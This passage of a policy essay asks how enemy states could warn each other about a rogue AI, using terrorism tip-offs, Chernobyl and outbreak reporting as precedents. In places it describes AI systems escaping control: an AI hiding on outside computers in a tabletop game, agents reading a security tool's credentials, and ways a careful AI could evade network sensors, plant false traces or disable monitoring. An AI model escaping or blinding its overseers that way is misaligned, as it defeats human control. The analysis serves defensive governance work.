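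The intruders turned out to be two 16-year-olds in California, guided by a teenager in Israel. Iraq came under suspicion without anyone planting evidence, because the approaching conflict made it a natural suspect and an ambiguous clue then seemed to fit. The government did not retaliate or formally accuse Iraq. Hamre recalled that after about a week officials thought the culprits were "probably hackers" (Kozaryn, 1998, *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*), but a foreign connection kept them from being sure. The FBI arrested the two Californians in late February.

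Solar Sunrise gives some reason for optimism, since officials corrected their mistake before anyone acted on it. But the investigators had advantages they would lack in a war. Harvard University gave the FBI its system records, and the owner of a computer the intruders had used saved his logs and offered them to the Air Force. The suspects lived in the United States and a friendly country. If the decisive logs had been in Baghdad, nobody would have handed them over. According to slides for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, attribution had already proved "very difficult" in a 1997 exercise and remained a problem after Solar Sunrise.

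A more recent case came amid a war with Iran. On July 26 and 27, 2026, a coordinated cyberattack hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota and took one town's treatment plant offline. Four days earlier, US agencies had expanded a warning about Iranian-affiliated hackers targeting industrial controllers. Within days of the attack, investigators were looking into whether Iran was responsible, according to CBS News's *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026). The National Law Review's *Cyber-Attack Downs More Than 30 Water Utilities Simultaneously* (2026) mentions speculation that the attack was revenge for attacks on a water treatment plant in southern Iran.

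Iran may well have been responsible. A researcher at the security company Tenable told The Hacker News, in *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026), that the methods were consistent with those of groups linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but state investigators could not yet say whether a single actor was behind all the incidents. In August, two groups with links to Iran claimed the attack, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026), while a joint notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency named no country. It is encouraging that, even in wartime, the agencies did not officially accuse Iran on the basis of a plausible suspicion.

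Hackers who support the enemy might also complicate a rogue AI case by claiming credit for damage they had not caused, which would strengthen a false suspicion while their own government was denying it. Unrelated crimes can add to the confusion. In the same weeks, a breach came to light at Micro-Comm, a Kansas company that makes controllers for water systems. A ransomware group that says it works for profit claimed responsibility, and the breach was apparently unconnected with the suspected Iranian campaign, as CNA reported in *Hack of water sector supplier draws FBI scrutiny*.

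CNA also reports that, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, hackers were using AI to make their attacks on Siemens equipment easier. As human attackers come to rely on AI, traces of an AI agent in a victim's systems will be weaker evidence of whether a person was in charge. A clue that was once ten times as likely to appear in a rogue AI's attack as in a human's might become only twice as likely, which would raise the 5% in the earlier example to less than 10%.

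### Unplugging every server

Correct attribution may still come too late. In a tabletop game in Washington based on *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of very rapid AI progress, an AI rebelled so openly that nobody could doubt the danger. The players, who included AI researchers and former government officials, agreed on an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers outside their control. Most of the players thought they had lost. They had also switched off every other AI that might have helped them against it.

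The result depended heavily on how capable the designers had assumed the AI to be. The game ended with the players predicting that the AI would regain power, but they did not play that part out. In another game, where the United States led an international agreement to pause AI development, the humans won easily. Timing plausibly explains the difference, since one group stopped before an AI had escaped and the other only afterwards. The months of delay are also worrying because the players who unplugged the servers had a clear warning and governments willing to act together, which two states at war would probably lack.

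## American terrorism warnings to Iran and Russia

The players in RAND's exercise wanted a way to warn Beijing about a danger to both China and the United States. American intelligence agencies already send such warnings to Russia and Iran when they learn that Islamic State, a jihadist group hostile to all three governments, plans an attack there. The United States was not fighting Russian or Iranian forces directly when it sent the warnings described here. But in 2024 it was giving Ukraine intelligence to use against Russian troops, and American officials blamed Iran for militia attacks on US personnel.

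### The duty to warn

The rule behind these warnings is Intelligence Community Directive 191, which James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, signed on July 21, 2015. The principle is at least several decades older, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (2015). Under the directive, published as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Duty to Warn*, an agency that obtains "credible and specific" information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting the victim. The directive also covers foreigners and threats to a building or other location. The text does not mention hostile governments, but a US official told CNN that the policy applies to adversaries too, according to Bertrand's *US secretly warned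 Iran before ISIS terror attack*.

An agency can waive the duty to warn if the intended victim already knows of the threat, if there is no reasonable way to deliver a warning, or if it has good grounds to think the victim is a terrorist, a drug trafficker or a violent criminal. It also need not warn people who are in danger only because they are taking part in an armed conflict. The broadest exception covers any warning that would "unduly endanger" American personnel, sources, methods, or intelligence or defense operations. During a war, officials could apply that exception to almost anything they knew about the enemy.

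Parts of the procedure favor warning. One senior officer confirms that the information is good enough for a meaningful warning, and a different one decides on any waiver. If officials are unsure whether the information meets the threshold and no exception applies, they should warn. When there is no time to consult other agencies, officials can warn first and notify those agencies within five days.

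To protect its sources, the agency writes a "tearline", an unclassified version of the warning that leaves out how it obtained the information. It can deliver this anonymously if nothing else would keep the source safe. The recipient learns what may happen but not why the Americans believe it. Even a tearline can expose a source. If only four plotters knew the target building, naming it tells the recipient that one of the four is talking or that someone is listening to them. A more specific warning is more useful but puts the source at greater risk.

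Nobody can enforce the directive in court, and outsiders have trouble checking whether agencies follow it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"* describes a lawsuit for records about Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist whom Saudi agents murdered in 2018. Four agencies, including the CIA, refused to confirm or deny that they had any. Publicly known warnings are therefore an unrepresentative sample. Most become public because a government wanted to thank the United States, or because an attack succeeded and officials wanted it known that they had given a warning.

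### St Petersburg, December 2017

The CIA's tip about an Islamic State cell in St Petersburg is the clearest success. On December 15, 2017, the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, announced that it had detained seven suspected members of the group and said they were preparing a suicide attack for the next day. The Moscow Times' *CIA Helped Russia Foil Terror Plot, Kremlin Thanks Trump* (2017) reports that the Kremlin credited the CIA, whose information was "enough to locate and detain the criminals". The suspects had planned to bomb Kazan Cathedral and other crowded places. Meduza's *From St. Petersburg to Crocus City Hall* (2026) recounts that courts later gave those detained fines and prison sentences.

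On December 17 President Vladimir Putin telephoned President Donald Trump to thank him for the tip and promised that Russia would pass on anything it learned about threats to the United States, according to MPR News' *Kremlin says Putin thanked Trump for CIA tip on bombings* (2017). Neither government published the tip, so it is unclear whether it named the suspects or only gave the FSB a lead. Two years later Putin thanked Trump for another tip, and the FSB detained two Russians over a planned New Year attack in the same city.

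The American and Russian intelligence services handled one urgent tip well in 2017, although relations between their countries were already bad. A year earlier the United States had expelled dozens of Russian diplomats, and it later accused Russia of interfering in its presidential election. Douglas London, a retired CIA officer who took part in the 2017 exchange, said it would be misleading to judge the intelligence relationship by this success. Everyday cooperation "was never good and it never got better", he told the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL in *What A Missed Terror Warning Says About U.S.-Russian Ties And Putin's Thinking*.

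### Kerman, January 2024

On January 3, 2024, two suicide bombers killed at least 95 people in the Iranian city of Kerman. The victims had gathered to commemorate Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general whom the United States had killed with a drone four years earlier to the day. Islamic State claimed responsibility. Three weeks later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had privately warned Iran before the attack.

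According to Israel National News, American officials told the Journal that the warning was early enough, and specific enough about the location, that it might have helped Iran prevent the attack or reduce deaths. It reached Iran more than a week before the bombing, according to Iran International's *Iran Ignored US Warnings Of Impending ISIS Attack* (2024). Officials did not disclose how the warning was sent. The United States and Iran have no diplomatic relations, so a neutral state may have carried it.

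Iran denied the Journal's report, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update* (2024). Nearly everything known about the warning comes from unnamed American officials, and both governments had reasons to distort the truth. The American account makes the United States look humane, and by confirming it Iran would have admitted that it failed to protect mourners after being warned. Even if the account is accurate, nobody outside Iran knows whether officials there disbelieved the warning, failed to pass it on, or tried and failed to secure a crowd of thousands. Kerman is therefore decent evidence that a state will warn an adversary even while that adversary's allies are attacking the state's personnel, but it shows little about how the adversary will react.

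### Crocus City Hall, March 2024

Far more is known about the warning to Russia two months later. On March 6 a CIA official in Moscow told the Russian authorities that IS-K, Islamic State's Afghan branch, was planning an attack, according to a New York Times account cited by RFE/RL. The warning named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of Moscow, as a potential target, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal. It also mentioned plans to attack a synagogue. RFE/RL's *U.S. Warning To Russia Reportedly Named Crocus Concert Hall* adds that the warning gave no date but said the attack could come within days.

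On March 7 the US embassy published its own alert, warning Americans that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings in Moscow, including concerts, and advising them to avoid such gatherings for 48 hours. The alert did not name the hall.

Russia took some notice of the warnings. On the day of the public alert, the FSB announced that it had stopped an Islamic State attack on a Moscow synagogue. A 15-year-old who worked in the hall's coat check later said that staff had received instructions on what to do in a terrorist attack, and that security checks had become stricter and included trained dogs. But the 48 hours passed without an attack. On March 19 Putin told senior FSB officials that the Western warnings resembled "outright blackmail" and were an attempt to intimidate Russian society. He also told them that their most important work was in Ukraine.

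Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall and set fire to the building. Russian media reported that specialized police took more than an hour to arrive and then waited another half hour before going in.

The two governments have disagreed about the quality of the warning ever since. The FSB's director called it "of a general nature", and the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service said it was too general to identify the attackers. The American ambassador replied that the written information was "concrete, timely, and credible". Early on, the Council on Foreign Relations judged from published reports that Russia had lacked the detail to take effective security measures. The later news that the CIA had named the hall weakens that judgment considerably. The Russian complaint still has some merit, because the name of a venue does not identify the gunmen or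 the day.

The hostile relationship also kept US officials from telling Russia more than was necessary, because they feared it might discover their sources or methods, according to a New York Times report quoted in Antiwar's *US Didn't Give Russia All the Information It Had About Moscow Terrorist Plot*. The Kremlin's spokesman cast doubt on that report. It is not publicly known what information the officials withheld or whether it would have saved anyone.

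Some American officials told the Post they suspected that the Russian services lowered their guard when nothing happened soon after March 7. The 48-hour limit came from the embassy's advice to American citizens, but it may also have affected how Russian officials read the secret warning. Meduza reports that Putin used the uneventful two days to dismiss the warnings.

The warning also did not settle who was to blame. The CIA had named IS-K in advance and Islamic State claimed the attack, but Putin and other officials kept asserting, without evidence, that Ukraine was involved. In early April, Russia's Defense Ministry said that about 16,000 people had signed military contracts in ten days, and that most candidates wanted to avenge the attack. Blaming Ukraine was obviously useful to Russia, which was at war with it. If a rogue AI carried out an attack and did not claim responsibility, a state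 could more easily blame its wartime enemy.

### Motives for warning and reasons for doubt

American officials say they send these warnings partly because they do not want innocent people to die. They also have more selfish reasons, since Americans in Moscow might have been at the Crocus concert and a government that passes on tips can hope to receive some. The Conversation suggests two further motives in that case, improving relations with Moscow and keeping Ukraine from getting the blame. Both are guesses, though the second fits the fact that Russia later blamed Ukraine.

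Recipients look for a hidden purpose in such warnings. The embassy's alert came about a week before a presidential election in which the Kremlin wanted a high turnout. Mark Galeotti, a British expert on the Russian security services, thinks the warning was sincere but that Putin took it for an attempt to frighten voters, since he might have done the same. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, a former US intelligence analyst, says the FSB and Putin assume that the United States is out to get Russia and easily dismiss information that does not fit that view (Schmitt, Sonne and Schwirtz, 2024, *Why Russia's Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack*).

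Taking a warning seriously can also be dangerous for the officials who receive it. The FSB used to work regularly with the FBI on cybercrime. In 2016 Russia arrested officers of the FSB's cyber unit for treason, and leaks to Russian media suggested that their work with American officials was the reason. An officer who remembers those arrests will be wary of vouching for an American message about a dangerous AI.

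American agencies have also mishandled a tip from Russia. In 2011 the FSB told the FBI and the CIA that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a Chechen man living in the United States, had embraced radical Islamism and might travel to Russia to join a militant group. The FBI spent three months on a background check and found no links to terrorism. Two years later Tsarnaev and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring 281. The Justice Department's inspector general found flaws in how the American agencies handled the tip, but noted that the FSB had not answered a follow-up request. The tip was about a danger to Russia, and the agencies needed a second exchange with the FSB to work out what else it might mean.

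A warning of a coming attack gives the recipient something to check, unlike an enemy's denial that it launched an attack. In 2017, the FSB could watch the suspects and search their homes without trusting the CIA.

### The Tsaritsyno warning of 2026

A new case can be compared with Crocus. On October 31, 2026, the US embassy in Moscow warned of a "credible threat of a mass casualty event" that same day at Tsaritsyno, a palace museum and park in the south of the city. The embassy gave the street address and said the US government was coordinating with the Russian authorities, according to the text in Enikos' *Συναγερμός στη Ρωσία* (2026). The Moscow Times' *FSB Arrests Minor Over Moscow Park Attack Threat After U.S. Tip-Off* (2026) reports that the FSB said it had received the information through "established partner channels".

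This time Russia acted within hours. The authorities evacuated the complex in the middle of a concert and sent about 50 officers, according to Mediafax's *FSB a reținut un minor suspectat că pregătea un atentat la Moscova*. The next day the FSB announced that it had detained a teenager and publicly thanked the Americans. He had posted on TikTok photographs of himself with what looked like an automatic weapon, and others taken at the park with the caption "I found a place". Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov then called such tips normal work between intelligence services, and said that Russia had helped the Americans too and the contacts were continuing, according to Говорит Москва's *Сергей Лавров назвал нормальной работой спецслужб передачу данных от США по Царицыну*.

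The communication clearly worked, but it may not have prevented an attack. IBTimes UK's *Russia's FSB Thanks US Over Alleged Moscow Park Plot* points out that the images and internet searches do not prove that the teenager had a working firearm or could have carried out an attack. The warning may also have been unusually easy to share. The FSB's account suggests, but does not establish, that the American tip came from the teenager's public posts, in which case the United States had hardly any source to protect.

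### Specificity or hostility

Two competing explanations for these outcomes are that a recipient acts when the warning is specific enough, or that it acts when its relations with the sender are good enough.

| Warning | What it specified | Relations with the United States | What the recipient did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg, 2017 | Enough to find the suspects | Poor, but the presidents were in contact | Detained seven people | No attack |
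| Kerman, 2024 | The location, by American accounts | No diplomatic relations; Iranian-backed militias attacking US personnel | Unknown; Iran denied the report | At least 95 dead |
| Crocus City Hall, 2024 | The group and the venue, but no date | US intelligence helping Ukraine fight Russia | Took some precautions, then dismissed the warnings | More than 140 dead |
| Tsaritsyno, 2026 | The site and the day | Disputes over Ukraine, but improving | Evacuated the park and detained a suspect | No attack |

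Specificity alone does not explain whether a warning works, because the warning to Russia named Crocus City Hall and the attack still happened. A narrower explanation fits better, which is that the recipient needs a suspect to arrest or a day on which to close the site. The Crocus warning included neither, so Russia would have had to guard a large venue for an unknown length of time.

The timing fits hostility as an explanation. The two disasters happened when relations were especially bad, and the Tsaritsyno tip followed weeks in which Trump had made substantial concessions to Russia on sanctions, according to Tiền Phong's *Nga bắt giữ thiếu niên nghi khủng bố*. But hostility cannot easily explain why, in March 2024, the FSB announced a raid to protect the synagogue but did not keep up security at the hall, when the same American warning had mentioned both. The FSB might already have been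 pursuing the synagogue plotters on its own, however, in which case we can conclude little from the comparison. IBTimes UK also cautions that no public evidence shows that Putin's remarks determined the security measures.

Four cases are too few to show whether warnings worked because they were more precise or because relations were better, particularly as the successful warnings had both advantages. The two explanations also overlap, because hostility can make a warning less precise. The United States distrusted Russia, so it left details out of the Crocus warning, and Russian officials then dismissed the warning as too general. This problem is likely to be worse between two states at war.

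### What an AI warning would give away

Much of the American procedure would suit warnings about a rogue AI. With a standing duty to warn, officials do not have to win a political argument each time they want to help an enemy, and the enemy has less reason to suspect a special motive. However, the present directive would cover few AI cases, because it is limited to killing, serious injury and kidnapping. An August 2015 post on the blog emptywheel, *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?*, raised the question of its reach. The directive might cover an AI that was disabling the machines in a hospital, but probably not one that was quietly copying itself between data centers, which is when a warning would do the most good.

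The Crocus case also suggests that a warning about a rogue AI should state how long it remains valid, and that the sender should follow up if nothing happens, since the AI could stay hidden for weeks. Public alerts are riskier than they are with terrorists, because a system that monitors the news, like the one in Gruetzemacher's thought experiment, would learn that someone had noticed it.

A recipient would also need to believe an AI warning more firmly than a terrorism warning before acting on it. Suppose a precaution causes a loss of C and would completely prevent a loss of L. It is worth taking if the probability that the warning is true exceeds C/L. With invented figures, closing a park might cause a loss of 1 and a massacre a loss of 1,000, so the threshold for closing the park would be 0.1%. If shutting down a government's data centers caused a loss of 200 and the AI threatened the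 same loss of 1,000, the threshold would be 20%. A government that thought its enemy's warning had a 5% chance of being true would therefore be right to close the park but leave the data centers running.

The hardest difference is that the most useful facts about a rogue AI would often be military secrets themselves. When the CIA named Crocus City Hall, it risked exposing an informant or an intercepted conversation, but the name of a concert hall had no military value to Russia. Sharing the rogue AI's weights would let the enemy study it and recognize copies of it, but would also give the enemy a working system. Logs of what the AI had done would expose the weak points in the sender's defenses. A description of how the sender had detected the AI would help the enemy look for it, but would also show the enemy's hackers how to avoid detection.

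A tearline could remove some of this. The sender might give only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, which would let the enemy recognize an identical copy without receiving the file. But the fingerprint stops matching as soon as the AI changes the file or splits it up. To help the enemy find altered copies, the sender would have to explain how its own monitoring works or how the AI behaves, and a defense ministry could plausibly object that this would "unduly endanger" its operations.

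## Chernobyl and the duty to report nuclear accidents

American agencies warn Russia and Iran of terrorist attacks under a domestic rule that they can waive. For nuclear accidents, states have a duty under international law to notify other states. Governments agreed on this duty five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, which the Soviet Union admitted only after Swedish instruments detected the fallout.

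### From the explosion to the announcement

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded at about 1:25 a.m. on April 26, 1986, during an electrical test, according to the Wilson Center. The Soviet government announced nothing that day or the next. On April 27 the first contaminated air reached Sweden, and radiation began to rise at some of the country's 25 permanent measuring stations, but nobody raised an alarm. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) reports that systematic collection of the stations' data began the following morning, after a nuclear plant had reported a problem.

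That plant was Forsmark, on the coast north of Stockholm. At about 7 a.m. on April 28, a routine check found radioactive material on the soles of a safety engineer's shoes. The chronology published by Laka, a Dutch nuclear energy archive, gives 9 a.m. because it uses Moscow time, which was two hours ahead of Swedish time, as WISE International explains. The staff suspected their own three reactors, so they sent about 700 people away and prepared to shut one reactor down.

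The radiation protection institute heard of the problem around 10 a.m. and soon learned of raised radiation levels elsewhere in Sweden, in Finland and in Denmark. At 12:15 the news reached the National Defence Research Institute, which ran very sensitive air samplers to check compliance with nuclear test bans. The defence institute concluded from the mixture of radioactive substances in its Stockholm sample that there had been a reactor accident. Weather data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union, which ruled out the Swedish plants and left five Soviet sites as candidates, including Chernobyl. Sweden had this answer by about 1 p.m., six hours after the alarm.

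When Swedish officials asked Moscow whether any of its plants had leaked, the Soviet authorities said no, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). A Swedish diplomat telephoned three Soviet agencies responsible for nuclear power, and each told him it had no explanation, according to a press report reprinted on a blog as *Saturday, April 26, 1986* (1986). Such denials went on for six hours, according to Time magazine. At 9 p.m. in Moscow, more than 67 hours after the explosion, a television newsreader read a four-sentence government statement. It admitted an accident and a damaged reactor, but did not mention radioactivity or when the accident had happened. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body for nuclear energy, heard from Moscow only on April 29.

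### Who knew, and why silence seemed rational

The Soviet leaders were themselves badly informed at first. According to documents in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), the plant's director reported that the fire was out and the reactor undamaged, and the Ministry of Energy's first official report relayed health officials' view that evacuation was unnecessary. By April 28 the leaders could no longer believe these reports. Most of the 45,000 people in the town beside the plant had left, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, was discussing how to bury the reactor.

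The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986) is a translated working record of that meeting. The prime minister said that the radioactive cloud had reached Vilnius the day before. The head of the KGB said that the population was calm, but that "only a small circle of people" knew about the accident. Mikhail Gorbachev, the party leader, wanted a quick statement, and several colleagues agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, said that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, worried about panic and suggested informing the friendly countries that bought Soviet nuclear equipment.

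Nobody in the record mentions Sweden or any obligation to warn neighbours. The record also omits the hour of the meeting, so it is not proof that the Swedish enquiries prompted the announcement. But Dobrynin's remark shows that at least one participant expected outsiders to find out.

Some of the officials who told the Swedish diplomat they had no explanation may have been telling the truth, since so few people knew. Those who did know had reasons to keep quiet. A criminal investigation was already under way, and local authorities could not act without orders from Moscow. The Soviet Union had never before acknowledged an accident at a nuclear power plant, and it had a rival that might exploit one. Jack Matlock, who worked on Soviet affairs at the White House, called the Soviet handling of Chernobyl a "PR fiasco" and saw "ways we can capitalize on this indirectly", though he warned against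 exploiting it too much.

Secrecy then made it harder for Moscow to be believed. On April 29 Western diplomats in Moscow could find no official willing to discuss the accident, and the American embassy was getting most of its information from Western radio, according to cables in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Nuclear Accident* (1986). The Swedish ambassador had submitted a long list of technical questions and received no answers. The same day, Soviet officials asked Sweden and West Germany for advice on putting out a reactor fire, as the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands Flee Soviet Disaster* reported. Rumours spread that more than 2,000 people had died. American intelligence analysts dismissed the official figure of two deaths as "preposterous", although it was correct for the first day.

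### The Convention on Early Notification

The IAEA's member states adopted two treaties at a special session from September 24 to 26, 1986. The one on reporting, the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), entered into force on October 27. Under its first article, the duty to report arises when three things are true:

- An accident involves a listed civilian or military facility or activity, such as "any nuclear reactor wherever located", a fuel plant or a waste store.
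- The accident releases radioactive material or is likely to.
- The release has crossed a border or may do so, and could matter for radiological safety in another state.

The state responsible must then "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that may be affected, giving the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must promptly follow up with what it knows about the cause, the size and composition of the release, the weather, its own measurements and the protective steps it has taken. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires only the data "as then available" and allows the cause to be "assumed", so a government has no excuse for waiting until it understands the accident.

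Several provisions would suit states in conflict. A state can send its notice through the IAEA, so it need not deal directly with the recipient. It can give information in confidence. Every party must name a contact point that is available at all hours. No article suspends these duties during a war, though none mentions war.

The list of facilities does not include nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" report other accidents, so reporting an accident with a warhead is voluntary. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers have all said they intend to report such accidents, but they are not bound to do so.

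The convention is weakest when a government denies that anything has happened. It sets no dose or quantity above which a release counts as significant, so the state that had the accident decides. The IAEA passes on the notices it receives but has no power under the treaty to investigate or to declare that an accident took place. The convention sets no penalty for failing to report. A state that feels wronged can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless the other state has opted out of that procedure, but only after a year of talks has failed, whereas Sweden needed an answer within an afternoon.

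It is also unclear how much the new duty added. On April 28, before Moscow had admitted anything, Sweden's energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, complained that whoever was responsible had ignored existing international agreements on warnings.

The companion treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), covers requests like the one Moscow made to Sweden and West Germany. A state can ask for experts and equipment directly or through the IAEA. The state it asks must promptly say whether it can help, but may refuse. The requesting state normally directs the work on its own territory, which makes it easier for that state to let foreigners in.

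### The duty in later accidents

Japan informed the IAEA on March 11, 2011, the day an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant. It could hardly have hidden a disaster that the world was watching on television. Details came more slowly. South Korea complained in April that Japan had released contaminated water into the sea without telling it in advance, and the plant's operator did not publicly confirm a meltdown until May. Fukushima was a fairly easy test of the duty to report, because Japan had an open government and nothing to gain from silence.

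In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance produced in reactors. The levels were too low to endanger anyone in Europe. Because the stations found ruthenium without the other substances that a damaged reactor would release, scientists suspected a plant that reprocesses used fuel. Wind calculations pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia has such a plant at Mayak. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of an accident, and none reported having had one. Russia denied that Mayak was the source.

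Detection gave Europe a probable source and an estimate of the danger, but no state has ever acknowledged responsibility for the release. Even if it did come from Mayak, Russia could argue that concentrations so low had no radiological significance for other countries, and that it therefore had no duty to report.

On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a naval test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company, Rosatom. The nearby city of Severodvinsk announced a brief rise in radiation, then removed the notice from its website. American officials later said the accident happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered missile from the sea. If so, the missile's reactor would seem to be covered by the Early Notification Convention, which applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located", but Russia could still argue that no significant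 release had crossed the border.

Within days, four monitoring stations in Russia stopped sending data, two on August 10 and two on August 13. They were part of the worldwide network that the test-ban treaty organization in Vienna uses to detect nuclear explosions. The organization said that the operators of the first two had reported communication problems, while a Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending such data was voluntary. Four failures so soon after an accident looked suspicious, though technical faults are possible. Russia can switch off stations on its own territory, but not those in Norway or Sweden.

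The war between Russia and Ukraine is the closest parallel to joint containment. Both governments have continued to report nuclear events to the IAEA. On February 24, 2022, Ukraine reported that armed forces had seized the Chernobyl site, and within a week Russia informed the agency that its troops controlled the area around the Zaporizhzhia plant. In August 2024, Russia reported finding the remains of a drone at its Kursk plant. The IAEA published these reports, so each side could read the other's.

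This is evidence that enemies will keep reporting to a third party while they fight. It is limited, though, because through 2024 the fighting had caused no release large enough to clearly trigger the convention, and many of the notices also accused the enemy. A government gains sympathy by reporting an enemy drone, but it would find it much harder to report that its own mistake was about to contaminate the other side.

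### Why detection did more than the law

The cases fit a simple calculation. Suppose a government loses D if it admits an accident and D + E if outsiders catch it hiding one. If it expects to be caught with probability p, its expected loss from hiding the accident is p × (D + E). Hiding therefore has a smaller expected loss than admitting whenever p is below D/(D + E).

With D and E both set at 1, the government will hide the accident if it sees less than a 50% chance of exposure. If it puts that chance at 20%, the extra loss E would have to exceed 4 to make admission the better choice. A treaty without a penalty is unlikely to raise E that much. Better monitoring that lifts the chance of exposure to 90% would make admission the better choice even with E at 1. War raises D, because the enemy can exploit the news. With D at 4 and E still at 1, the threshold rises to 80%, so even a 90% chance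 of exposure would only just be enough.

The calculation leaves out the 2017 ruthenium-106 release, which outsiders detected but could not make anyone accept responsibility for. It also leaves out shame, habit and the wish to protect people, all of which the convention may strengthen. Still, the Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident within hours of Sweden detecting radiation in 1986, before the convention existed, while in 2017 and 2019 the duty to report led to no public admission that radiation had crossed a border.

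Detecting an accident also helps a country when the responsible state never admits to it. Without Moscow's cooperation, Sweden could still send up aircraft to sample the air and keep cows indoors where grass was contaminated. But it could not learn from its own measurements what was happening inside the reactor, or when another cloud would arrive, as one did around May 9.

Monitoring can also clear an innocent state. When a rumour of another Soviet accident later spread through Western Europe, Sweden put its monitoring stations on alert and Moscow called the story "completely groundless", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radiation Rumors Alarm West Europe*. The denial was believable this time because instruments detected no significant rise in radiation. A state falsely accused by its enemy of losing control of an AI would benefit from the same kind of check.

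### What could serve as fallout from an AI

Fallout crosses borders, so an affected country can collect it on its own territory without asking permission. Its composition shows what kind of source it came from, and the wind indicates the rough direction of that source.

The nearest equivalent for a rogue AI would be the traces it leaves on other people's computers. Hugging Face recovered records of many of its attackers' actions from an outside service, along with the name of an OpenAI server. Researchers also run network telescopes, which are blocks of unused internet addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so traffic to them often comes from a program searching for machines to infect. A network of such sensors in several countries could show an AI spreading indiscriminately, perhaps before the state it came from admitted anything.

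A careful AI would leave much less evidence. It could attack only selected machines and avoid unused addresses, or copy itself over encrypted connections that look like ordinary business traffic. Australia learned from OpenAI that an OpenAI agent had gotten into a government server. Satellite images can show large data centers and sometimes help analysts estimate their power use, but they cannot show whose instructions the computers are following.

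Identifying the source would be harder too. Radioactive substances decay at known rates and cannot imitate one another, whereas an AI or an enemy could plant false traces. If the model's weights are public, recognizing the model does not reveal who was running it. An AI might also disable the sensors. OpenAI's agents could perhaps have done this when they read credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. The Nyonoksa accident is a reason to keep sensors in several countries, and for AI they should also run on separate systems.

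### A notification treaty for AI

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) treat Chernobyl as evidence that a disaster can produce binding rules that governments had previously resisted. They recommend drafting treaties before an AI crisis, settling the scope and main obligations but leaving other parts adaptable to the event. They also want states to agree on "red lines" that would trigger procedures such as threat reporting if crossed. As an example of a text prepared in advance, they cite an amendment to the ozone treaty that American officials had drafted years before governments adopted it in 2016.

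They do not set out an AI version of the 1986 convention. Its main provisions could be adapted to AI fairly easily, but the difficulties created by war would be harder to remove.

| Provision | Nuclear convention | Possible AI version | Difficulty between enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may cross a border and matter for safety | An AI outside its operator's control that may reach foreign systems | The reporting state decides whether this has happened |
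| Recipients | The IAEA and states that may be affected | A technical body and the states at risk | An AI could reach almost any state, so the list may include everyone |
| Content | Time, place, assumed cause, measurements | Time, affected systems, signs of infection, steps taken | The same facts expose weak defenses |
| Military cases | Weapons accidents voluntary | Military AI probably voluntary | In a war, military systems may be the likeliest source |

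Wilkinson and colleagues raise several objections to their own hopes. They write that the United States has little incentive to accept limits on its AI companies, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights. They also conclude from the COVID-19 pandemic that a crisis is least likely to produce cooperation when its origin is disputed, experts have become politicized and governments can blame one another.

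The Soviet Union was clearly to blame for Chernobyl, but other governments still completed two treaties with it in five months. By then, however, nobody disputed where the fallout had come from. The IAEA also already had staff and guidelines on sharing information. AI has no body with comparable standing, although the United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

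Governments would also give up less under a notice requirement than under limits on development or inspections of model weights. A state could promise to report an escaped system without revealing how the system was built. The military exception is harder to settle. Governments that left warheads out of a treaty on nuclear accidents seem unlikely to include their cyberweapons in a treaty on AI, but an escaped cyberweapon is one of the cases where an enemy would most need the warning.

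## Outbreak reporting under the International Health Regulations

States have reported infectious diseases to one another for much longer than they have reported nuclear accidents, and under more detailed rules. The International Health Regulations bind nearly every state. They require a government to tell the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, about any outbreak on its territory that might endanger other countries. A rogue AI would resemble an outbreak more than fallout, because it could keep copying itself in each country it reached.

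### SARS and the rules of 2005

The International Health Regulations rest on a bargain that dates from 1851, when governments met to coordinate their measures against cholera. Under the two principles that *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes, states report disease early and other states limit the damage their response does to trade. By the 1970s the system barely functioned. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the rules covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever, and governments routinely neglected them.

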